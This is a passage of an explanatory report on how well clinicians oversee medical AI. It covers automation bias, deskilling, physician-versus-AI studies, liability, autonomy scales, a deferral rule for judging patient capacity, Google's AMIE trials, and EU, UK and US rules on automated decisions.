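When the system's advice was wrong, the very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating more than twice as often as the beginners, but they still gave the wrong one more than half the time. These figures do not show how often radiologists go wrong in practice, because a product that gave wrong advice on 12 out of 40 mammograms would probably not stay on the market.

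Reviewers may also lose the knowledge they need. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published an observational study of four endoscopy centres in Poland that had started using AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

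The study can't show that AI caused this drop. The obvious explanation is that the doctors had come to rely on the highlighting and searched less carefully without it, but nobody randomly assigned patients to colonoscopies with or without AI, so the patients examined unaided in the second period may have had fewer adenomas. The centres also did far more colonoscopies in that period, counting the ones with AI, so doctors may have hurried. The study is still a good reason to look for skill loss elsewhere. If AI did cause the drop, the doctors would also be worse at a reviewer's job of spotting growths that the program had missed.

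### Whether the program does better alone

Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (JAMA, August 2026) that if a program is more capable than the clinician reviewing it, her corrections may do harm. They write that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at taking histories, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They expect it to be ready to do some of these tasks alone by 2030. Emanuel adds in Southwick (2026), *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that the more accurate the program becomes, the more likely a doctor's correction is to be a mistake.

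The Khoslas stand to profit from medical AI. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* adds that Emanuel is a venture partner at an investment firm with healthcare holdings and that Baker-Butler is his research assistant. The oncologist Vinay Prasad, who finds the thesis plausible, replies that most JAMA essays are by people who profit from what they recommend. The conflict of interest is a good reason to check the evidence, which is mixed.

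The essay relies mainly on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. According to Medical Economics, people working with AI did better than people alone where people had outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone where the AI had outperformed people. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies likewise found that physicians with AI did no better than AI alone.

*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists eight recent comparisons of physicians and AI. Three of them, two by Goh and colleagues and one by McDuff and colleagues, tested physicians alone, physicians with a model and the model alone:

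| Study and task | Physicians alone | Physicians with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh, 2024: diagnostic reasoning, six written cases | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh, 2025: managing patients, five written cases | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff, 2025: right diagnosis among ten suggestions, 302 published cases | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

The physicians never improved on the model's performance, although they hardly worsened it in the 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues. *AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues. Physicians in that trial did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they used it for a first or second opinion, but again did not clearly beat the AI alone.

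These results are an imperfect test of clinician review. In the trials by Goh and colleagues, physicians could use GPT-4 as they liked alongside their other resources, and might have asked it poor questions. They did not receive its finished answer to approve or reject. The dermatology study comes closer to that arrangement. In 219 of its cases, either the physician or the program was right at the start, but not both. The physicians ended up with the right answer in 141 of these cases, whereas they would have been right in 171 if they had always accepted the program's answer.

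So the physicians did worse than if they had always agreed with the program, which supports the essay. They rejected good advice 61 times and gave in to bad advice 17 times. But a reviewer who always recognised the better answer would have been right in all 219 cases and 94 per cent accurate over the whole study, compared with about 87 per cent for the program. Review could therefore have improved on the program's accuracy, but these physicians mostly could not tell when their own answer was better.

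Several of the studies that the essay cites as evidence of AI's superiority gave doctors a harder task than they face at work. In the study of AMIE, Google's conversational system, actors played the patients, and the doctors interviewed them by text chat, which the doctors were not used to. On 56 difficult cases, Microsoft's diagnostic system was right about four times as often as physicians, but the physicians had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. *AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) describes Microsoft's claim that the system would also reduce testing costs as preliminary and unverified in clinics.

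In another comparison, OpenAI's o3 listed the correct diagnosis first in 60 per cent of 377 cases, while 20 physicians did so in 15.9 per cent of a 302-case subset. The physicians' figure appears to come from the study by McDuff and colleagues, which tested a different model. The cases were real, but editors had written them up with enough clues to reach the diagnosis.

Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026) does cite a study of real patients, in which a system at Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital, made optimal recommendations in 77.1 per cent of 461 urgent-care visits, compared with 67.1 per cent for the physicians. Shahriar, in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, notes that the researchers had excluded 133 visits in which the system's confidence was too low for it to make a recommendation. The experts who judged the recommendations knew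 which ones came from the AI, and eight of the study's authors worked for the company that makes it. In 111 disagreements, at least one recommendation was inadequate or potentially harmful. The physician's was worse in 71 of these and the AI's in 40, so even in this study a doctor who could recognise those 40 would have improved on the system's results.

A 2023 trial is harder to criticise on these grounds. Patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under ordinary care. But adjusting a dose towards a target is a narrow task with a clear measure of success.

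Epocrates, a medical reference service, notes in *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) that the essay makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors. The essay also dismisses a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. GPT-4 and o3 are also old now. Their age probably strengthens the essay's case, since newer models tend to do better, but it isn't safe to assume they do better with real patients until someone has tested them.

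Eric Topol, a cardiologist who writes about AI, called the thesis unproven for this reason. Ranji also wants trials that measure what happens to patients. Emanuel agrees that few such trials exist, and blames rules on liability, regulation and payment for hindering them.

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), replied that Emanuel might be right about the tasks, but that "medicine is not a collection of tasks". In a framework published the same week, the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society say that doctors remain responsible for weighing competing risks and fitting decisions to each patient's circumstances, preferences and goals. In Advisory Board's *AI and physicians*, Jolene Ackerson, a former physician assistant in neurological intensive care, says that she sometimes acted on instinct when scans and scores showed no change, and that doing so altered the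 outcome each time. Judging instinct from such cases also requires counting the times it was wrong.

Doctors overwhelmingly agree with the AMA. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports a survey in which 99 per cent wanted to keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. This shows that hospitals would find it hard to remove doctors from these decisions, but doctors also have a stake in the question. In replying, Whyte also concedes a lot. If AI is better at the tasks, it is hard to defend having a doctor check its diagnoses, and the best remaining argument for involving a doctor is that she helps decide how to act on them.

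### Being free to overrule

A doctor may notice an error, know the right answer and still go along with the program. Toro-Tobon and colleagues explain why with their example of the thyroid cyst. Nobody is likely to blame the endocrinologist for ordering a needless biopsy, but if she trusts her own reading of the scan over the program's flag and the cyst turns out to be cancer, she may be liable for the delay.

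They conclude that "clinician in the loop" moves responsibility for the software's safety from developers to doctors. The developer built the software and had some say over how many false alarms it would raise, yet the final guarantor of its safety is the doctor, who sees one output at a time and often can't know how the software reached it. The arrangement also suits the companies; Physicians Practice notes that many vendors present a doctor's review of every output as the safe and responsible way to use their products.

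In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this pattern a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator who had little control over a failure absorbs the blame for it, which protects the technology. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. Public discussion focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on the automation, which had left them little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them in an emergency.

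Experiments with mock jurors suggest that doctors are right to worry about overruling software. In 2021, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked about 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose patient had been harmed. Participants blamed doctors less if they had followed a program's advice to give the standard treatment, but rejecting a program's advice to give an unusual treatment offered no similar protection. In a 2025 study by Bernstein and colleagues, participants judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 56 per cent sided with the patient when the case involved no AI, about 73 per cent when an AI had flagged the bleed, and 50 per cent when the AI had missed it too.

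The participants were members of the public judging invented cases, and courts may decide differently. Agreeing with the program is also not a complete defence, since EMARKETER notes that the law generally expects doctors to exercise independent judgement when they use AI. But a doctor who wants to avoid a lawsuit still has more reason to agree with the program than to correct it.

Developers don't necessarily have to carry all the responsibility, because a doctor who bore none would have less reason to look carefully at the scan. The objection is to holding doctors responsible for errors they had no realistic chance of catching.

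### Having time

Abulibdeh and colleagues argue in *Who's really in the loop?* (2026) that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce clinicians' review to cursory approval. *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports a similar argument by the legal scholar Price, who thinks careful oversight is least likely in poorly funded hospitals, where staff are most rushed.

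Giving clinicians more time would not be enough to ensure that they catch the system's errors. The physicians in Pakistan had twelve and a half minutes per case, and bad advice still lowered their scores. On a ward, a doctor may have to approve a program's output between patients, so reviewers probably do better in the trials than they would in practice.

Review also takes up the time the software was meant to save. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that in the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with GPT-4 took 519 seconds per case and those without it took 565, a difference that could have been due to chance. In the 2025 trial, physicians with GPT-4 did better but took longer. A hospital that buys such software to see more patients will therefore be tempted to shorten the review.

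### Reviewing judgements about capacity and consent

Nobody appears to have tested how well clinicians catch a program's mistakes about capacity, so any conclusion here is an inference from studies of other tasks. The biggest difference between those tasks and judging capacity is feedback. Most of the studies had a correct answer to score against, and a radiologist who wrongly dismisses a flag may find out when the cancer grows. Judgments about capacity have no such answer. If a doctor accepts a program's mistaken finding that a woman lacks capacity and surgeons amputate her leg, neither her recovery nor her death shows whether she was able to decide. She may protest, but patients who lack capacity also protest.

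Reviewers would therefore have little chance to learn when to trust the program, and they might not notice their own skills declining. Budzyń and colleagues could count adenomas, but no comparable figure would show that a doctor was gradually asking patients fewer questions.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to a program when its output is harder to check, which suggests that doctors would defer a lot when assessing capacity. But the physicians in most of these experiments had only the written case, which was also what the model had. A doctor assessing capacity can talk to the patient, and may discover that the patient follows Portuguese much better than English or has never been told about the smaller operation. The doctor is therefore more likely to know something the program does not, provided that she has the conversation rather than only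 reading the program's summary.

Errors of omission may be the greater danger in screening. Doctors already tend to overlook incapacity in patients who agree with them, and if a program does not flag such a patient, the doctor has a second reason not to look. The Boston emergency-department program failed to flag 97 of 134 patients who lacked capacity, so a doctor who took the absence of a flag as reassurance would miss most of the patients the program was supposed to help find.

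Fear of liability could also push doctors towards overriding refusals. Suppose a program lists Mrs Candura as incapable, her doctor disagrees and respects her refusal, and she dies. Her daughter's lawyer will find the warning in the record and ask why the doctor ignored it. Operating on a capable patient against her will is also a serious legal wrong, but the doctor could at least cite the program's assessment in his defence. His easiest way to protect himself would therefore be to accept that assessment, even though the law presumes that Mrs Candura has capacity.

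When a surgeon reviews a chatbot's consent conversation with a patient, she can check its statement about the risk of infection against published figures, and she may find fewer mistakes to correct as chatbots improve. A risk the chatbot left out is still harder to spot, particularly if the transcript is full of references to an approved leaflet.

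## Designing the point at which the system stops

Clinicians miss many of a program's mistakes even when they review every output. A hospital therefore has to decide beforehand what the program may do and when it must hand a case to a person. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* argues that requiring a human in the loop is not enough, because existing rules do not define how oversight should grow as software gains autonomy.

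### Five levels of autonomy

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, November 2026) offers a scale for designing the point at which the system stops. The examples in the table are invented.

| Level | Name | Example for a patient with an infected foot |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The program displays her blood results |
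| A1 | Advisory decision support | It recommends an antibiotic |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | It fills in the prescription, which takes effect when a doctor confirms it |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | It renews the prescription by itself, within limits the hospital has set |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | It manages the infection from day to day and changes the treatment as she improves or gets worse |

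At A2, the program starts to prepare actions that are ready to carry out, and a person must knowingly authorise each one. At A3, nobody has to authorise the particular case at the time. So a clinician is in the loop at A2 and at most on the loop at A3.

Liu and Liu classify a task together with the action that follows from it, so the same software can sit at different levels in different hospitals. Four tasks from the consent process would fall on the scale roughly like this:

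| Task | With a person's approval | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging possible confusion | A0 if the program shows a nurse's observations, A1 if it recommends an assessment | A3 if it calls in a psychiatrist by itself |
| Drafting a capacity note | A1 if the clinician writes the conclusion, A2 if her signature puts the program's conclusion into effect | A3 if the finding takes effect unsigned |
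| Preparing a consent form | A2 | A3 if the form reaches the patient before a clinician approves it |
| Booking an operation | A2 if the surgeon confirms the booking | A3 if the program books a slot as soon as the patient signs |

The capacity note is the easiest of these to misjudge. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* sorts medical tasks into four tiers and puts draft documentation among those suitable for AI assistance, on the grounds that it is low-risk and easy to verify, and does not directly enable any action. Tasks that nobody should delegate include high-stakes judgements that are hard to verify or could do irreversible harm. Drafting a capacity note looks like routine documentation, but the note contains one of these judgements. Surgeons may amputate on the strength of a finding that the patient is "unable to weigh the risks". A program could safely record what the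 patient said, provided that the clinician writes the finding herself.

A patient may find it harder to refuse an operation once it is booked and a team is waiting, even though anyone can cancel the booking. C's surgeon scheduled the amputation while C was still refusing. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* distinguishes drafting an order from placing it, and recommends putting human oversight before irreversible actions instead of adding a nominal review at the end. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* proposes that a program's authority should shrink as the chances of correcting its errors fall. On that principle, a program might move an operation three weeks away but should not change the schedule on the morning of surgery.

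The scale classifies software by how independently it acts, which is a poor guide to how much harm it can do. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* makes this point with two tools at the same level, one summarising administrative records and the other explaining consent to people who may join a trial. An A1 tool that wrongly remarks that a patient "probably lacks capacity" could likewise do far more harm than an A3 tool that reschedules blood tests.

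The level numbers are not standard either. In *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, level 2 means advice, whereas A2 means the program carries out an action once a person confirms it. A hospital buying software should therefore specify the permitted actions in the contract, not only a level. Liu and Liu accept that A1 or A2 may remain the right level for a task. They also accept that independent researchers still have to test whether different people would classify the same system the same way.

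### A rule for deferring

Even at a fixed level, some cases are safer to leave to software than others. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting software act alone on cases that meet set criteria and limiting it to supporting the clinician on the rest. Handing a case to a person in this way is called deferral.

For capacity, a simple rule would compare the expected costs of three options. Let *p* be the probability that the patient lacks capacity, *F* the cost of accepting an invalid consent, *G* the cost of overriding a capable patient, and *H* the cost of having a person assess her. Treating her as capable is a mistake with probability *p*, so its expected cost is *pF*. Declaring her incapable is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so it costs (1 − *p*)*G*. An assessment costs *H*, if the assessor always gets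 the answer right. The system therefore

- may treat her as capable if *pF* < *H*, which means *p* < *H* ÷ *F*;
- may declare incapacity if (1 − *p*)*G* < *H*, which means *p* > 1 − *H* ÷ *G*;
- otherwise defers to a person.

(If assessments were so expensive that both conditions held, the system would choose the cheaper mistake.)

Suppose, for illustration, that a woman agrees to an amputation and that *F* = 20, *G* = 50 and *H* = 1. These values imply that setting aside a capable woman's consent is as bad as fifty unnecessary assessments. The system may treat her as capable if *p* is below 0.05 and declare incapacity if it is above 0.98. At *p* = 0.2, the expected loss is 4 if the system treats her as capable and 40 if it declares her incapable. An assessment has a loss of only 1, so the system requests one.

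| Decision (illustrative costs) | *F* | *G* | *H* | Treat as capable below | Declare incapacity above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amputation | 20 | 50 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| Blood test | 2 | 50 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| Blood test, if overriding her also matters less | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Amputation, when assessors are scarce | 20 | 50 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.96 |

An invalid consent to a blood test does little harm, so the first threshold rises to 0.5. Like the sliding scale, the rule takes account of the stakes, but they change only how readily the system asks for an assessment, not how much the patient has to understand or appreciate.

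### What the rule leaves out

Somebody has to set *F* and *G* for each decision, because medical data can't supply them. The third row of the table shows why this matters. Overriding a capable woman's decision about a blood test seems a smaller wrong than overriding her decision about an amputation, but if *F* and *G* reflect this, the rule lets software take minor decisions away from people on weaker evidence. A patient in a care home might lose dozens of small choices this way without anyone having examined her.

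Refusals need a separate figure because *F* measures the harm of accepting an invalid consent, whereas accepting an invalid refusal of life-saving surgery could kill the patient. If the hospital set the figure for refusals at 200, the first threshold would fall to 0.005 and almost everyone who refused would face an assessment. Doctors already tend to doubt patients who disagree with them, and the program would make that habit a policy.

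The last row is worrying for a different reason. *H* should include the distress that Mirza and Appel describe, but a hospital would probably count staff time first. If half its psychiatrists left, *H* would rise, and the program would let patients proceed without an assessment that it would have required the week before.

The rule also assumes a perfect assessor. Suppose instead that assessors miss half of the patients who lack capacity but never judge a capable patient incapable. In the amputation example, the expected loss from deferring becomes 1 + 10*p*, because some invalid consents still get through, and the first threshold doubles to 0.1. Deferral is therefore less worthwhile when assessors are poor, though training them would be a better response than bypassing them.

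The probability *p* must also be calibrated. Of the patients the program gives a probability of 4 per cent, about 4 per cent should lack capacity. If 15 per cent do, treating everyone in this group as capable produces an average loss of 3 per patient, three times the loss from assessing them. The emergency-department model of Sandlin and colleagues estimated probabilities too poorly for such a rule, and the limit on its flags did not account for the loss from missed cases.

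Calibration is especially hard to check near the upper threshold. Among 100 patients with a score of 0.98, two should have capacity. If four do, declaring incapacity is twice as bad as arranging an assessment. But even a perfectly calibrated program would make four or more of these errors in about one in seven groups of 100, so a hospital would need many more cases to detect the problem. It would also have to judge every case against other people's opinions about capacity.

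A ban on automated findings of incapacity removes the upper region whatever *p* is. The system can then only do nothing or request an assessment, so *G* no longer affects its choice. By the rule's own measure, the ban adds very little expected loss. At *p* = 0.99, declaring incapacity would have an expected loss of 0.5 and an assessment has a loss of 1, so the ban adds 0.5. The added loss can never exceed that of one assessment per patient. Anyone who thinks that only an authorised person may take a decision away from a patient can therefore have that protection with little added loss, even if the software is excellent.

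The ban does not cover the lower region, which still needs careful design. The law already presumes that adults have capacity, so a program that finds nothing wrong need not report that the patient is capable. It should display nothing, because a green tick beside her name could discourage her surgeon from checking, much as a perfect quiz score might.

### A system that waits for a physician

Google has adapted AMIE, its conversational system, so that it can take a patient's history but must withhold individual medical advice until a physician has reviewed the case. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes this version, called guardrailed AMIE or g-AMIE, and counts as advice any diagnosis or recommendation tailored to the patient.

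One part of g-AMIE interviewed the patient. A second part screened every reply before the patient saw it and rewrote any that contained advice, making up to three attempts. When the interview ended, a third part wrote a clinical note and a draft message to the patient with a proposed diagnosis and next steps. The physician could read the transcript, edit the note and message, and either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. On Liu and Liu's scale, the message is A2, but the interview is closer to A3 because nobody approves the questions.

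Actors played patients in 60 invented cases. They went through each case by text three times, once with g-AMIE, once with one of 20 early-career physicians, and once with one of 20 nurse practitioners or physician assistants. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians had to withhold advice. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the cases without knowing who or what had conducted the interviews, and 19 other physicians evaluated the results.

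| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Draft messages the reviewer accepted, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Correct diagnosis listed first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |

When one actor asked whether the problem could be something serious like cancer, g-AMIE acknowledged the worry and declined to discuss possibilities. It had some lapses, but in none of them did it definitely give advice. Physicians took about 40 per cent less time to review its work than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

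The review itself did less well. The reviewers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 cases and worsened them in 13, and the evaluators thought that 26 of the messages lacked appropriate edits. This gives some support to Emanuel's warning, which Southwick reports, that human oversight may lower performance as models become more accurate. But the physicians also consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up and often added that a patient needed more urgent care, which the diagnostic scores do not capture.

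Several features of the study favoured the software. Vedadi and colleagues had designed the procedure for the software, and the clinicians had no training in interviewing patients without giving advice, which is not how physicians normally work. The judgements about what counted as advice are also not very reliable. A single evaluator rated each interview, and when three people had labelled 1,309 turns of earlier conversations, they agreed on only 80 per cent. Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the study and employed the researchers.

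g-AMIE stops at the wrong point for judging capacity. It withholds its conclusion from the patient but shows it to the physician before she has formed her own. The physician also never meets the patient, and some reviewers complained that they had no easy way to contact the patient directly. A physician can often diagnose from a good history, but she cannot tell from a summary whether the patient was following the conversation or just agreeing politely.

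### Tests with real patients

Google has since tried AMIE in a clinic. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had it interview 100 adults by text up to five days before urgent appointments at a Boston primary care practice. A physician watched every conversation live and never had to stop one. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90 per cent of the 98 cases they analysed. Blinded raters judged the clinicians' treatment plans more practical and cheaper than AMIE's, and about equally safe.

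*The Lancet* published the study in October 2026. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that the supervisors flagged one hallucination and clarified clinical points in five conversations. According to Digital Trends' *A clinical study with Google's special chatbot shows a strong future*, the patient's clinician read the transcript before 44 visits, found it helpful for preparation in 33, and thought it could have changed the approach in 25. A system that stops for a clinician's review achieves little if the clinician doesn't read what it produced. In the preprint, clinicians returned surveys for only 60 visits, and in 16 of those they had not had a chance to read AMIE's material.

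This study did not test g-AMIE's rule, because AMIE told patients about possible diagnoses before they saw a clinician. It also had no comparison group, so it gives only weak support to the headline of Google's announcement, Schaekermann (2026), *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. It provides little evidence about patients whose capacity is in doubt, because Brodeur and colleagues excluded mental health complaints, required a computer and English as a primary language, and obtained written consent from every participant.

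A larger trial may be more informative. Google announced a randomised study with Included Health, an online care provider, in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes that study as ongoing. It appears to have no published results yet. There also appears to be no published test with real patients of a system that withholds advice as g-AMIE did.

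### A sequence for doubtful capacity

Suppose the woman with the gangrenous foot agreed to an amputation yesterday. Overnight, a nurse noted that she had asked three times where she was. Nobody has questioned her capacity, because she agreed. A hospital could combine the pieces above into a sequence for handling her case, although nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence.

The program first gives the doctor its reasons for checking on the patient, which are the nurse's note and a painkiller she began taking yesterday, so that the doctor can look for delirium. If its only reason were that she had arrived by ambulance, the doctor could see at once that the flag was weak. Flagging capacity problems has been tested only on old records, and no study shows that giving reasons helps. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, visual explanations did not stop biased recommendations from misleading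 clinicians. The reasons should therefore point to things the doctor can check at the bedside.

The program gives no provisional verdict, such as "probably lacks capacity" or a percentage, either on screen or in the patient's record, where the next doctor might treat it as a finding. The case for withholding a verdict comes from research on automation bias in diagnosis. The g-AMIE study suggests that software can do this fairly reliably, at least when actors play the patients. Whether it improves judgements about capacity is untested.

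Next, the doctor talks to the patient and records her own assessment, including the patient's answers, before she can open the model's estimate. Evidence that this order protects her judgement is weak. Physicians in the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues also answered first, and still abandoned correct answers in 17 of the 48 cases where the program was wrong. But with this record, a hospital could count how often doctors changed their findings after seeing the estimate, and check whether they mostly changed them to "incapable".

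If the doctor and the model disagree about a patient's capacity, the doctor should ask the patient another question instead of settling on a judgment between the two. The model's estimate might reasonably prompt a second look at a finding of incapacity, but it should never be enough by itself to change a finding of capacity to one of incapacity. If the model is as poorly calibrated as the emergency-department program, the hospital would do better not to show the estimate at all.

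Support and reassessment have the best evidence of any step. By the third explanation, people in a manic state understood as well as others did, and treating the cause of delirium can restore capacity. So the doctor reviews the painkiller, finds the patient's glasses, explains the operation again in the morning and sets a time to reassess her if she still cannot decide. A chatbot could repeat the explanation whenever she wanted it, but trials of consent chatbots have mostly not included patients like her. How long the surgeon can wait depends on the condition of her foot, and may be only hours if gangrene is spreading.

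If the doctor still finds her incapable, she needs a way to challenge the finding before anyone operates, unless the emergency leaves no time. C got his injunction because a solicitor reached him two days before the scheduled amputation, but a confused woman is unlikely to call one herself. The hospital's software could notify an independent advocate as soon as the doctor records the finding, and hold the booking until someone has explained to her how to object. This would be a sensible use of A3, since the program would be acting alone to protect her decision. Cases such as C's and Mrs Candura's show that outsiders sometimes reverse these judgements, but no trial has measured whether automatic notification would help more patients appeal.

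Finally, the hospital has to look for patients the program missed. Dinc and Ardic, in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, recommend monitoring how often clinicians override a system, whether its performance drifts, and whether it works less well for some groups. Overrides reveal false alarms, but they cannot reveal a confused patient the program never flagged, because her doctor had nothing to override. To find such patients, the hospital must also assess some of those the program didn't flag.

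Even a small random sample can be useful. In the earlier calculation for the emergency-department program, 72 of every 930 unflagged patients lacked capacity, so careful interviews with 100 of them would find about eight. The other 92 would have their capacity questioned only to produce an estimate, which is the harm Mirza and Appel warn about. The interview would be less threatening if staff explained that it was a check on the hospital's software and let patients decline without consequence. However, patients who decline may differ from those who agree, so the count of missed cases would still be uncertain.

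## What laws and professional bodies reserve to people

A hospital that designs its own stopping points still has to obey the law. Some rules on medical AI reserve a decision to a person, some let software act but require someone to oversee it, and some require only that patients be told about it. Suppose a woman refuses an amputation and a program scores her capacity to make that choice. If the law reserved the judgment of capacity to a person, the score could not settle whether her refusal stands. Under an oversight rule, someone would have to be able to check the program and stop it. Under a disclosure rule, the hospital would have to tell her that it had used one.

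### Decisions based solely on software

The best-known reservation is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, formally titled *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A decision that uses health data needs either explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest, with safeguards in both cases.

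A finding of incapacity would almost certainly count as such a decision, because it takes away a patient's power to refuse surgery. The exception for consent would be awkward to use. If the patient cannot understand what an automated assessment involves, her consent to it is invalid. Capacity concerns one decision at a time, so she might understand the assessment but not the surgery. But a person would first have to check whether she understood the assessment, which is much of the work the program was supposed to save. In practice, a hospital would probably need a statute that allowed automated findings.

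Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so most decision support falls outside it. If a doctor reads the score, talks to the patient and reaches her own conclusion, the decision is not solely automated. It is less clear whether Article 22 applies if she signs whatever the program produces, but the ruling on credit scores by the EU's highest court suggests that it might.

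The European Commission has proposed changing the article. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), a compromise text from the Council, which represents the member states, dropped the change. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that the member states have since agreed a negotiating position on the wider package, but talks cannot begin until the European Parliament agrees its own. The 2016 wording applies until the talks finish.

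Britain has already replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*. Under the UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The new articles make it easier to automate decisions that use ordinary data but keep tight limits on those that use health data. Anyone subject to an automated decision must receive information about it and be able to comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene.

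Requiring "meaningful" human involvement is a better test than requiring any human involvement, since a doctor who approves fifty findings in a morning would struggle to pass it. However, ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations defining what counts as meaningful. A government with many patients waiting for assessments might be tempted to set the standard low.

### Insurers, therapists and repeat prescriptions

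American states have reserved narrower decisions. Health insurers can refuse to pay for treatment they consider medically unnecessary, but California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on that ground. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may determine medical necessity. The ban doesn't cover approvals, so it protects patients only against losing treatment they need. A ban on automated findings of incapacity would likewise require a person to act before the patient lost anything.

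Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, passed in August 2025, allows licensed therapists to use AI for administrative work and some supporting tasks. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. The fine for a violation can reach $10,000.

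Of these laws, Illinois's ban on detecting mental states comes closest to covering the assessment of capacity. A program that listened to a patient and estimated whether she was deluded would seem to do what the ban forbids. But the Act governs therapy, so it probably does not apply when a hospital doctor assesses whether a patient can refuse an amputation.

Utah, by contrast, announced a pilot in January 2026 in which software from a company called Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions without a doctor approving each renewal. The pilot relies on a state scheme that relaxes ordinary rules for AI experiments. It covers about 190 common drugs and excludes painkillers with a risk of abuse, ADHD drugs, and injections. Under the announced plan, doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the software acted alone in that class.

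On Liu and Liu's scale this is A3, delegated action within set limits. Renewals are a sensible place to try it, because the software only continues a treatment that a doctor chose and the patient agreed to. But the patient's agreement may be years old. A patient with early dementia could answer every question about her blood-pressure tablets correctly and no longer understand why she takes them. A doctor who saw her for the renewal might notice, though doctors also miss many cases of incapacity.

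### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, including AI in medical devices that need outside certification. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's text of the Act as amended in July 2026, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

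Article 14 does not reserve medical decisions to anyone. A program could adjust a patient's drip all night and comply, provided that a nurse could supervise and stop it. The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. The article does not require this confirmation before someone acts on a program's judgment that a patient cannot refuse surgery.

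Article 14 also names automation bias. Developers must supply the system in a way that enables its overseers to stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, point out that this is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and they doubt that anyone can enforce a duty about awareness. They also argue that the Act puts too much of the burden on developers, since automation bias depends partly on the setting. For example, a developer cannot control how many patients a hospital gives each doctor.

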